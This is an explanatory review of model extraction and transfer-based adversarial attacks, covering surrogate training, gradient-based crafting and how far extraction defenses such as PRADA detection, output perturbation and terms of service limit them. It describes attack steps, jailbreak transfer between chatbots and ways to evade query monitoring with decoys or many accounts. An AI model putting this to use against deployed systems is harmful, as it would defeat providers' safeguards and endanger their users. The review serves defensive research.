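# Do defenses against model extraction stop adversarial attacks built on surrogate models?

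## How a copied model is used to attack the original

Model extraction means training a copy of a machine-learning model on the original's outputs. Companies seldom release their valuable models. They keep the weights, the model's internal numbers, on their own servers and offer access through an API, an interface that takes a customer's input and returns an output. A customer can still save the inputs and outputs and train another model on them. Providers usually fear the copy as a cheap rival product, but it can also be used to attack the original. An attacker can examine the copy's internals, work out which inputs make it err, and send those inputs to the original, which often errs on them too. Providers have defenses against copying, and how much these also hinder the attack depends largely on how good a copy the attack needs.

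The model behind the API is the target model, and the attacker's local copy is the surrogate. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of the field, lists many other names for the surrogate, including substitute, knockoff, student, clone and stolen model. Language model providers use the term distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is also an ordinary way for developers to compress their own large models into smaller ones.

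### Adversarial examples and the gradient

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early cases against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that following gradients was an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

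A hypothetical service sorts photographs of road signs into stop, yield and speed limit. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the service's model receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It computes a score *z* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). For one photograph of a stop sign, it returns 0.60 for stop, 0.30 for yield and 0.10 for speed limit. Since 0.60 is twice 0.30, the stop score is higher than the yield score by ln 2, about 0.69. An attacker who wants the answer "yield" has to close that gap.

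Suppose that each score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, and that the yield and stop weights for each number differ by 0.01, with either one larger. Changing one number by 0.03 barely changes the gap between the two scores. Changing all of them by 0.03, each in the direction that favours yield, moves the gap by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.92, and the answer flips (as long as the speed-limit score stays behind). A person would still see a stop sign. Random changes of the same size would typically move the gap by only about 0.02, because they mostly cancel out. The attacker therefore needs to know only which way to change each number.

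A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is. If "stop" is correct and the model gives it a probability of 0.60, the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. The input gradient is the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest. A simple attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input number up or down by the same amount ε, following the sign of the gradient: *x*\* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*). Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows. Because real networks are not weighted sums, the gradient's direction can change as the input changes, so stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each.

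Anyone who has the weights (white-box access) can calculate this gradient directly. An API customer sees only the model's answers (black-box access). In the road-sign service, a small change to a single pixel barely moves the three probabilities. If the service returns only the top class without probabilities (label-only output), the customer will nearly always see "stop" both before and after the change. An attacker can still estimate the gradient by sending many variants of one image, and NIST says recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. But the attacker has to repeat the process for each new image. With a trained surrogate, the attacker can compute gradients for any number of images.

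### From queries to attack

An attack through a surrogate has four stages: query, train, craft and send. The attacker of the road-sign service first submits photographs and records the answers. The query budget, which is the number of queries the attacker can afford or can make before someone stops the account, limits how many photographs the attacker can submit. The attacker then trains a surrogate on the recorded pairs. In the crafting stage, the attacker works entirely on their own machine. They have the surrogate's weights, so they can compute its gradients and use them to alter photographs until the surrogate classifies a stop sign as "yield". Finally, the attacker sends the altered photographs to the target. Only the first and last stages involve the provider's servers, which limits where the provider can intervene.

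An adversarial example that fools the surrogate may not fool the target. When it fools both, it transfers, and the transfer rate is the share of examples that do so. The rate depends on which examples are included in the denominator. Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs. Of these, 80 fool the surrogate, 48 of those 80 also fool the target, and the other 20 fool neither model. The transfer rate is 60 percent of the examples that fooled the surrogate, or 48 percent of all the examples the attacker made. Oliynyk and colleagues define the rate more strictly, starting from inputs that both models classify correctly and counting only examples that fool the surrogate, but not every experiment uses this definition.

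Some adversarial examples transfer to the target even from a model trained without any of the target's answers. A classifier that the attacker trained on public photographs of road signs may share some of the target's weaknesses because both learned the same task. The transfer rate from such a model is the baseline transfer, and no defense against extraction can remove it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) assumes the attacker has no contact with the target while crafting examples, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests images crafted on public models against closed commercial systems, including GPT-5.4. Defenses against extraction could remove only the transfer that the target's answers add to this baseline.

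Extracting a language model involves the same first two stages, but with text instead of labels. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes attacks that copy a model's behaviour from attacks that recover part of the model, such as one layer of weights. Its example of copying behaviour is Model Leeching, in which the attacker sent task-specific prompts to ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and trained a much smaller model on the replies.

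### The 2016 demonstration

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the first practical demonstration of the whole sequence against a remotely hosted neural network. Their attacker knew neither the target's architecture nor its training data and saw only the labels it returned. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection to MetaMind, a company whose API trained and hosted classifiers for its users. After 36 hours, MetaMind gave them access to a digit classifier with 94.97 percent accuracy, but not to its internals.

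They began training the surrogate with only 150 digit images that the target had not trained on in one run, and 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad in another. Random noise had proved useless for queries, so after each round of training they shifted every image slightly in a direction to which the surrogate's answer was sensitive, asked MetaMind to label the shifted images, and trained again on the enlarged set. Each round doubled the number of images. The paper reports a total of 6,400 queries, which is 100 images doubled six times; starting with 150 would give 9,600. They repeated the procedure on digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services, using logistic regression, a much simpler model, as the surrogate.

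| Target | Surrogate | Queries | Share of crafted images that the target got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMind | Neural network, 150 test images | 9,600 (by the doubling formula) | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Neural network, 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | Logistic regression, refined querying | 2,000 | 97.72% |

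These attacks were untargeted, and their success rates need some discounting. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large, though people could still read the digits. The rates are calculated over all images crafted from the test set, including those that the target would have misclassified without the perturbation (about 8 percent for the Amazon and Google models). Amazon's model was a logistic regression, the same kind as its surrogate. The "commercial" targets were small digit classifiers that the researchers had commissioned. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the Google service was for training models on a user's own data, unlike Google's ready-made Cloud Vision API. More important for judging defenses, the original paper reports no baseline for surrogates trained without these services' answers, so nobody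 can say how much of the 84 percent depended on MetaMind's answers. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), found that adversarial examples transferred between quite different kinds of models, which suggests that the baseline may not have been small.

The copies in the experiment were poor. The two MetaMind surrogates read 81.20 and 67.00 percent of test digits correctly, against the target's 94.97. The weaker one misread one digit in three, which would make it commercially worthless, yet nearly four in five of the images crafted on it fooled the target. On a separate traffic-sign task, the least accurate surrogate (60.12 percent) did about as well as the more accurate ones or better, and Papernot and colleagues concluded that surrogate accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. Their comparison of nine surrogate designs on digits does not quite support this, because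 the more accurate designs mostly transferred better. The best, at 82.81 percent accuracy, reached 75.74 percent transfer, while one at 71.25 percent reached only 43.48. The designs also differed in other ways, so accuracy may not have been the cause. The results show that an inaccurate copy can be good enough for an attack, but they don't establish that accuracy makes no difference.

The same researchers tried the attack on targets with defenses against adversarial examples. Training that only flattened the target's gradient around each input stopped attackers who worked directly on the target, but examples crafted on the surrogate still succeeded because its gradient was not flattened. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, worked when those examples were strong enough. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 in both training and attack,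 1.31 percent of the surrogate's examples fooled the target. Adversarial training makes the target harder to fool, whereas defenses against extraction leave its weaknesses in place and try to keep attackers from finding them. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) calls keeping a model secret "one partial mitigation" for adversarial examples.

NIST reports that researchers also used a surrogate to get past a security product, Proofpoint's email protection. They trained a shadow model and applied what they learned from it to the real system. NIST knows of no resulting attack in the wild.

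### Three goals for a copy

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) divide attackers who extract models into those who want the model's value and those who want to prepare another attack. They also distinguish accuracy, which is how often the surrogate is right, from fidelity, or agreement, which is how often it gives the target's answer, right or wrong. Much earlier work had blurred this distinction.

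A surrogate that suits one purpose may not suit another. Suppose the road-sign service misclassifies 10 photographs in a test set of 100, and a surrogate misclassifies 8 entirely different ones. The surrogate is more accurate than the target, 92 percent to 90, and would work well as a competing product. But it disagrees with the target on 18 photographs, so agreement is only 82 percent. A faithful replica has to reproduce the target's 10 mistakes, including the wrong class given to each photograph. An attacker needs a surrogate whose gradients point in directions that also work on the target. Such a surrogate may confuse speed-limit signs with many other signs and still reveal how to make the target classify a stop sign as a yield sign.

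There is a theoretical reason to expect that evading a classifier takes fewer queries than copying it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies detectors that split all possible inputs into two sets, one of them convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). Learning where the boundary runs can take a number of queries exponential in the number of input features, but finding one input that evades the detector with close to the smallest possible change takes only polynomially many, for the kinds of change the paper mainly studies. The evader can leave most of the boundary unknown. The paper's algorithms query the detector directly and train no surrogate, so the result does not directly apply to attacks that transfer from a surrogate.

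A surrogate that agrees less with its target can still produce adversarial examples that transfer better. Juuti and colleagues measured agreement and transfer on traffic signs, with about 110,000 queries per surrogate. When they generated queries by random colour changes, agreement was 62.5 percent, and the target put 27.5 percent of the surrogate's targeted examples in the class the attacker wanted. When they steered queries with the surrogate's own gradients, agreement was only 47.6 percent, but targeted transfer was 84.8 percent.

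Full probabilities, however, are more useful to an attacker than to a would-be competitor. When the target returned them instead of labels, the copy's agreement with the target rose by at most 3 percentage points, while targeted transfer on the traffic signs rose from 25 to 35 percent (with 50 starting images per class and no generated ones). Probabilities seem to carry information about the directions in which to alter an image, which a competitor hardly needs.

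An attacker with a near-perfect copy of a model can use it to craft inputs that reliably fool the original. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of small two-layer networks almost exactly, and every adversarial example crafted on the copies worked on the originals. The recovery took roughly 600,000 queries for the smallest network in that test and nearly five million for the largest. Ordinary training on a target's answers produces a less exact copy, which may still disagree with the target on many adversarial inputs even if the two agree on most everyday ones. When the researchers trained clothing-image classifiers repeatedly on the same labelled data, varying only the randomness of training, the resulting models agreed on 93.4 percent of test images but on only 67.1 percent of adversarial ones.

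### Three families of defense

Providers can change what the model returns, try to detect extraction as it happens, or forbid it. Researchers have mostly judged the technical defenses by how they affect the copy's quality and its similarity to the original. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks ten defenses for language models. It scores surrogates on capability, agreement with the original and text quality, alongside each defense's own measure, but does not score how well adversarial attacks transfer from the surrogate to the original.

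A provider can change outputs to give away less information. The road-sign service, for example, could round 0.60 to 0.6, report only the two most likely classes, or return only a label. A provider can also use output perturbation, which alters the returned probabilities or text so that a model trained on them learns less or learns something wrong. Language-model APIs that return only text already withhold the probabilities, and newer anti-distillation systems rewrite the text. Honest customers also receive the altered answers, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of service quality as a central difficulty. Coarser outputs completely defeat some attacks, such as the exact recovery of weights by Jagielski and colleagues, which needs raw scores to many decimal places. Withholding probabilities would not have stopped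 the attack on MetaMind, which used only labels.

Detection defenses look for signs of extraction in a client's queries. PRADA, for example, tracks how far each new query lies from the client's earlier ones. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for ordinary clients, but they bunch up when an attacker generates queries in small, regular steps. The provider can then block the account or degrade the answers it returns, but late detection helps less because the attacker keeps every answer received before the alarm. A defense-aware attacker, who knows the defense and adjusts to it, is also a harder test for a detector than the attacks available to its designers. NIST notes that defenses against adversarial examples have a long record of failing against such attackers.

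A provider's terms of service can forbid customers to train other models on its outputs, and the provider can close accounts or go to court over a breach. Such a ban does not make the outputs less informative. To enforce it, the provider must discover the copy and prove where it came from. Liu and colleagues describe two kinds of methods that can help. Provenance methods embed a signal in a model's responses that a surrogate trained on them should inherit. Lineage tests compare a suspect model's answers to diagnostic questions with the target's. Both can identify a surrogate only after someone has trained it, and both require the provider to have a suspect model to examine.

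## Three views on whether the defenses help

Researchers disagree about whether defenses against extraction help against adversarial attacks. Some think the defenses give partial protection. Others think they fail unless the provider harms its own service. A third group thinks an attacker can bypass them by using public models. The researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "stop".

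### Secrecy as a partial protection

Juuti and colleagues argue that no known defense protects a model against all adversarial examples, so a provider should at least keep the weights from the attacker. Without the weights, the attacker has to query the target repeatedly. Each query costs money, needs a suitable input, and gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. They advise providers to keep the model confidential and to monitor each client's queries over time.

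Juuti and colleagues also recommend hiding the target's architecture. In tests on digit classifiers, they paired surrogates and targets of five designs, and a mismatch reduced untargeted transfer in 19 of 20 combinations. A mismatch hurts a competitor copying the model less, because a surrogate more complex than the target usually agreed with it as well as a surrogate of the same design did. They dismiss coarsening or altering probabilities as a defense against copying, since labels are enough to train a good copy. But withholding probabilities lowered transfer in their tests, so it can still be worth doing to defend against adversarial attacks.

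Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, explain that a closer copy should be more dangerous because a change that misleads one model is more likely to mislead another that responds to similar inputs in similar ways. They trained imitations of the Google, Bing and Systran translation services. Adversarial inputs made using the Google imitation fooled Google about twice as often as inputs made using a model trained independently on public data. They also designed a defense in which the service generates 100 alternative translations and returns an accurate one that would push an imitator's training in the wrong direction. In a test on their own translation model, the defense lowered the rate at which attacks transferred from the imitation to the original, though not to the level they measured between two independently trained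 models.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He applied the idea to chatbots by studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. They trained one model on another's answers to harmless questions, mixed with some of its own refusals. This made the two models' internal representations more alike, and jailbreaks found on the trained model then worked better on the other. A provider whose model refuses every harmful request would still supply the answers this method needs. A close copy may not be necessary, though, because among 20 models with publicly available weights, strong jailbreaks transferred well between some dissimilar pairs as well as all the highly similar ones.

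### Useful answers are good training data

A surrogate needs to learn from the same correct answers that customers pay for. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues extracted text classifiers built on BERT, a freely available language model, and used the copies to find misspellings that fooled the originals. They concluded that both the copying and the attack succeed "unless the performance of the victim model is sacrificed".

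They tested two defenses: making the returned probabilities sharper or flatter, and adding random noise to them. Heavy noise reduced attack transfer the most, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy on news topics from 94.5 to 76.4 percent. A copy trained on the noisy answers reached 89.0 percent.

A copy can outperform the service it learned from because random errors harm a customer more than a learner. If the road-sign service gave its customers a random wrong label one time in ten, a surrogate trained on 10,000 of its answers would still have 9,000 genuine ones, and the wrong labels would contain no pattern for it to learn. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested label flipping at this rate on models that classify the nodes of a network and still found extraction hard to defend against.

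Extraction from labels alone also now takes fewer queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tried 180 attack configurations on image classifiers that returned only labels, using at most 45,000 queries each. Earlier attacks that relied on artificial images usually needed millions. They also found that surrogates reproduce a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so a provider that made its model more accurate would also make it easier to copy faithfully. They measured the surrogates' accuracy and agreement with the target, but didn't test whether adversarial examples transferred.

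In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and Haghifam (2026) find the same conflict in language models, where outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. They tested several defenses against student models, which are trained on the target's outputs. These students gave more weight to the most instructive examples and recovered substantially more mathematical ability than tests with ordinary students had suggested.

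The results of He and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion. Returning only labels lowered transfer on all four of their datasets, by 8 to 15 percentage points, without making any answer less accurate. Some customers need the probabilities, but losing them is much less harmful than getting wrong answers. Random noise is also a weak test of altered outputs. Wallace and colleagues chose alternative translations for their misleading effect, which lowered transfer but slightly reduced translation quality and required a good deal of extra computing.

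Newer defenses also choose changes meant to harm the attacker's student model. *ADS-C* (2026) says that earlier defenses of this type all sacrifice utility for protection. It adapts a method to classifiers that uses a hidden stand-in for the student to choose the most harmful change to each answer. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters the style of a language model's answers, and the damage to students persisted after a paraphrasing program reworded them. But the damage was lower scores on school mathematics problems, and a student that is worse at mathematics could still be a good surrogate for an attack.

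### Attackers who never copy the target

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) expect most attackers of security-sensitive services to use publicly available models. Such an attacker only has to download a model made for the same task, and needs no training data or skill in training models. Sitawarin and colleagues call secret weights, label-only output and monitoring "inadequate on their own" because adversarial examples transfer without knowledge of the target's weights.

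Transfer attacks give the target few queries to monitor. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a transfer attack as one in which the attacker sends the target no queries while crafting the adversarial examples. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, write that the attacker may then need to submit only one input. They regard such attacks as the most realistic and threatening kind, because keeping the weights secret prevents attacks that need them and rate limits hinder attacks that need many queries.

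Attacks on closed commercial models support this argument. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) crafted images using three open image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers a model can process. They sent the images to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and other models, and counted an attack as successful if the target's description of the altered image closely matched its description of a different image they had chosen. The attacks often succeeded, and defenses against extraction could not have prevented them because the researchers had trained no surrogate on the companies' answers. But the researchers compared their method with earlier attacks and not with a surrogate trained on the target's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much extraction would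 have added.

The argument also holds only if a suitable public model exists. Many exist for road signs and everyday photographs, but there may be none for a bank's fraud detector, which is trained on private records.

### Preventing, reducing or raising the cost

A defense might be said to stop an attack if it prevents the attack altogether, lowers its success rate, or increases the resources it requires. In the road-sign service, suppose that 20 percent of all the photographs an attacker crafts on a public classifier fool the target. For photographs crafted on an extracted surrogate, the rate is 60 percent, or 40 percent if a defense was running during the extraction. The attacker can still use the public classifier, so a defense against extraction could at most lower the rate from 60 percent to 20 percent, and this one achieves half of that reduction.

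If the transfer rate is *s* without the defense, *d* with it and *b* at a baseline without extraction, the defense removes (*s* − *d*) / (*s* − *b*) of the increase in transfer rate that extraction causes. Wallace and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate that their defense removed about 20 to 40 percent of this increase, but they called their baseline very rough.

How much a lower attack success rate helps depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the attacker can keep trying and each attempt is independent, a drop from 60 to 40 percent raises the average number of attempts per success from 1.7 to 2.5, a small nuisance. The same drop would matter far more in tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where, as Sitawarin and colleagues point out, one failure can expose the attacker immediately.

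Some defenses make extraction more work without preventing it. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a proof-of-work scheme, which makes each query take more computation but leaves the answers unchanged. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew how their detector, PRADA, worked would need at least three decoy queries for every useful one to avoid an alarm. With a budget of 10,000 queries, that leaves at most 2,500 useful answers. That might be enough, since the 2016 attack on Amazon's digit classifier took 800 queries. The fees are often small. In a study by He and colleagues, the cheapest extraction cost $7.10, and even ten times that would deter few attackers. The extra time, the need for more accounts and the risk of discovery may deter them more.

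Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that nobody can say whether a defense works without first stating the attacker's limits. These are the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts available and the ways the API lets the attacker interact with the model. Computation on the attacker's own machine doesn't count toward these limits. In their case study, deleting repetitive passages that a defense had added to the answers made the student model significantly more accurate without any extra queries.

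The three views can all be correct at once. Juuti, Wallace and their colleagues claim only that their defenses lower the attack's success rate or raise the cost of extraction. He et al. have good support for their claim that a provider cannot prevent the attack while keeping its service intact, but their label-only results show that the provider can make the attack less successful. The argument from public models also rules out prevention, and it implies that the cost of extraction doesn't matter to an attacker who has a good enough public model.

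*PubDef* combines two of these views. Sitawarin and colleagues want providers to use every available secrecy and monitoring measure. They assume that attackers then cannot send many queries, and that attackers lack the data or skill to train their own surrogate. They train the target to resist adversarial examples crafted on public models, which secrecy and monitoring cannot stop. Fenaux and colleagues also see value in secrecy. In their tests on 181 image models, attacks transferred better when the surrogate and the target both had a defense against adversarial examples or both lacked one. Concealing whether the target has such a defense could therefore help.

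### Where the views really part

The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts. The first is how closely a surrogate must match the target before its adversarial examples transfer. If transfer rises steadily as the match improves, anything that hinders copying gives some protection. But if a crude copy is enough, a defense could make the surrogate worthless as a product without stopping the attack. The translation and jailbreak experiments suggest that a closer match helps, but the 2016 attack on MetaMind succeeded with a surrogate that misclassified a third of the digits.

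It is also unclear whether altered outputs that impair a student's learning spoil its gradients too. Even the effect on learning varies with the extraction method. Liu and colleagues found that one defense for language models hampered a method that builds queries from templates and follow-up questions, but had little effect on two methods that took their questions from a fixed pool.

Detection may come too late to stop an adversarial attack. PRADA does not test for extraction until it has received at least 100 queries, and Juuti and colleagues found that it usually raised an alarm soon after an attacker switched from natural images to generated ones. The adversarial attack then depends on how well a surrogate trained up to that point works. An attacker might also never trigger an alarm. Liu and colleagues found that detectors could barely distinguish extraction with natural-looking questions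 from ordinary use, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat PRADA by spreading queries over enough accounts.

Contracts and account bans may restrain a company that sells a copied model more than an attacker who uses one to fool a security filter. The company has a business to lose and a product that the original provider can examine, while the attacker can keep the surrogate private and may not care about breaking a contract. Libon and colleagues treat terms of service, like rate limits, as constraints on the query budget that an attacker may find ways around.

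It is also unclear how often attacks built on a public model usually fool the target. If they succeed nearly as often as attacks built on a copy of the target, even a perfect defense against extraction gives very little protection. To measure the difference, researchers have to attack the same target through two surrogates, only one of which was trained on the target's answers, and allow the same changes to the inputs. Wallace and colleagues made this comparison for Google's translation service.

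## What a surrogate needs before its adversarial examples transfer

For small changes to an input, an attack transfers if the surrogate's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's. How closely the two directions must match depends on how much the attacker is willing to change the input.

### How much of the attack gets through

Take one photograph, and let *g* be the target's input gradient there and *ĝ* the surrogate's. Over a short distance the loss is close to a straight line. Adding a small change δ to the photograph therefore raises the target's loss by about δ · *g*, which means multiplying the change in each input number by that number's gradient and adding up the results. An attacker who has the target's weights, and who may make a change of total length ε, does best by moving along *g* itself. That raises the loss by ε‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient.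 An attacker who has only the surrogate moves along *ĝ* instead, and the target's loss rises by

Δ*L* ≈ ε · ‖*g*‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if following the surrogate makes the target more confident in the right answer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and pointed out that the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. With a cosine of 0.3, the attacker gets 30 percent of what the target's own weights would have given.

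In the simplified road-sign service, the yield and stop weights differed by 0.01 for each of 3,072 input numbers, and the attacker had to close a gap of 0.69 between the two scores. Suppose a surrogate gets the size of every difference right but the sign right for only 65 percent of the numbers, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The cosine is then 0.65 − 0.35, or 0.30. If the attacker uses this surrogate to change every number by 0.03, the target's gap shrinks by 0.28 instead of 0.92, and the service still returns "stop". Changing every number by just over 0.075 flips the answer. A surrogate only modestly better than guessing can therefore be enough if the attacker is willing to alter the image more.

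A defense against extraction spoils the surrogate, which can reduce only the cosine in the formula. The surrogate's accuracy isn't one of the terms. The attacker chooses ε, and ‖*g*‖ is a property of the target. A provider can shrink ‖*g*‖ by training the target differently, and Demontis and colleagues found that models with smaller gradients were harder to fool, but that is a defense against adversarial examples in general.

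### Where the approximation fails

Demontis and colleagues note that the straight-line approximation holds for small changes, and for larger ones only if the model's loss curves little. Over a longer distance, the target's gradient changes direction, so its direction at the original photograph is no longer enough to predict how the loss will change. The loss can also rise without the target giving a wrong answer, as in the failed attempt on the stop sign.

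Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found a case where the formula seems to predict the wrong result. They compared five public classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The gradients of different models were almost at right angles, which should mean almost no transfer. But when the researchers took 100 photographs that all five models classified correctly and moved them a long way along one model's gradient, by about 23 brightness levels out of 255 for a typical pixel, each of the other models misclassified between 75 and 93 percent of them. Changes of under 2 levels transferred poorly.

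Their explanation is that the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted answer changes, lined up well even though the gradients did not. The number of dimensions may also matter. An ImageNet photograph typically enters a model as about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in that space usually have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. A cosine that looks negligible can therefore be many times larger than chance would produce, and a long step increases its effect.

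Targeted attacks were much harder to transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that images crafted on one model almost never made another model give the particular wrong answer they wanted. A targeted attack has to produce one specific class out of a thousand, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. They got many targeted examples to transfer only by crafting each image against several models at once.

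### Evidence on alignment and smoothness

To test their formula, Demontis and colleagues trained a simple and a complex version of several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They varied complexity mainly through regularization, a penalty in training that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. The two versions had similar accuracy. As predicted, surrogates whose gradients lined up better with the target's kept more of the white-box attack's effect. The simple versions were also better surrogates on average than the complex ones, even when the researchers trained them on only a fifth of the data. The main results held in a second test on Android malware, where the attacker could add but not remove app features.

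The researchers trained all of these surrogates on separate data with the correct labels, not on the target's answers, so the experiments measured baseline transfer. The results show that alignment predicts transfer between independently trained models, but not how much extraction increases alignment.

Some other similarity between the models could explain the correlation between gradient alignment and transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a more direct test with 16 pairs of small digit classifiers. The researchers trained half the pairs to have parallel gradients and half to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92 percent for the parallel pairs and 17 percent for the perpendicular ones. The networks were small and the task was easy, but the test is good evidence that gradient alignment itself makes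 attacks transfer.

A surrogate's gradient can align with the target's at the starting photograph but change quickly as the input changes. An attack that takes many steps can then end at a weak spot that exists only in the surrogate. Researchers call a model smooth if its gradient changes slowly. *TRS* (2021) derives a guaranteed minimum transfer rate that rises with the similarity of the two models' gradients and falls as the models become less smooth.

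Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, showed that an attacker may have to trade a surrogate's smoothness against the similarity of its gradient to the target's. Adversarial training with very small changes made a model a better surrogate than ordinary training did, but large changes made it a worse one. The researchers explain that adversarial training makes the surrogate steadily smoother but turns its gradient away from the target's. They also tried common ways of altering training images to improve a model's accuracy on new ones, and found that the surrogates that did best on new images were the worst for transfer.

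Accuracy does affect the minimum rate of transfer that Zhang and colleagues derive, which falls as either model's error rate on unaltered inputs rises. This is partly because they count an attack as transferring only if both models classified the original input correctly. A real attacker only needs an altered stop sign to fool the target, even if the surrogate misclassified the original.

Training a surrogate for longer can also make it less useful to an attacker. *Going Further* (2023) reports that adversarial examples transferred best from surrogates early in training, before they were fully trained. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) builds its attacks on undertrained models, which it defines as worse at their task than the fully trained version. A defense that only keeps a surrogate from reaching its best accuracy could therefore leave it just as useful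 for attacks, or make it more useful.

### Gradient cosines in vision-language models

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* extends the measurements to models that match pictures with captions. The surrogate was one version of CLIP, a widely used model of this type, and the targets were another version of CLIP and two models with a different design, ALBEF and TCL. The researchers compared attacks built on a real photograph with attacks built on random noise or on the average of all photographs. The attacks built on noise or the average image aligned less well with the gradients of ALBEF and TCL and transferred less well to them. Alignment and transfer declined less on the other version of CLIP.

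With a standard attack and a perturbation limit of 8/255, 13.5 percent of the examples crafted on the first version of CLIP fooled the second, compared with 3.3 percent for ALBEF and 4.8 percent for TCL. These rates cover only photographs for which the target had originally retrieved the right caption. No surrogate had been trained on a target's answers, so the related models were already better aligned.

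The researchers then tried to improve the direction of an attack without retraining the surrogate. They estimated which part of the surrogate's gradient was specific to that model by running the attack on a nearly meaningless image, then subtracted most of that part. With ALBEF as the surrogate, this raised transfer to the two CLIP models from 56.9 to 70.1 percent and from 59.3 to 70.9 percent. Transfer to TCL, a model closely related to ALBEF, fell from 93.3 to 91.9 percent. The surrogate was the same throughout, so its accuracy cannot explain these changes.

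The method changed the attack in a direction barely aligned with the targets' gradients, with average cosines between 0.0008 and 0.0082. Even so, in 76 to 99 percent of cases, the corrected images raised the targets' loss more than the uncorrected ones did. An attacker can repair a poor gradient after the last query, so a provider that has distorted a copy's gradient in some regular way can't assume the distortion will last.

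### A worse copy that attacks better

The experiments by Juuti and colleagues did involve extraction, and they separate agreement from transfer most sharply. In their traffic-sign test, the copy that agreed less with the target produced far more successful targeted attacks. Their other results make the pattern clearer:

| Target | How the attacker chose queries | Queries | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
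| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs | Photographs only | 430 | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| Traffic signs | Method from the 2016 demonstration | 110,880 | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Traffic signs | Gradient steps towards random classes | 110,880 | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Traffic signs | Random colour changes | 110,880 | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Digits | Photographs only | 100 | 82.9% | 6.5% |
| Digits | Method from the 2016 demonstration | 102,400 | 95.1% | 10.6% |
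| Digits | Gradient steps towards random classes | 102,400 | 97.9% | 39.3% |

Agreement here is averaged over the classes, so a rare type of sign counts as much as a common one. Targeted transfer is the share of all crafted images that the target model assigned to the attacker's chosen class, with nine chosen classes for each starting image.

Of the four traffic-sign copies, the one made with the 2016 method had by far the lowest agreement with the target model, yet its adversarial examples transferred better than those from the copy with the highest agreement. For digits, two copies had almost the same agreement, but their transfer rates differed nearly fourfold. The 2016 method also used a shorter, fixed training schedule, so the queries may not explain the whole difference.

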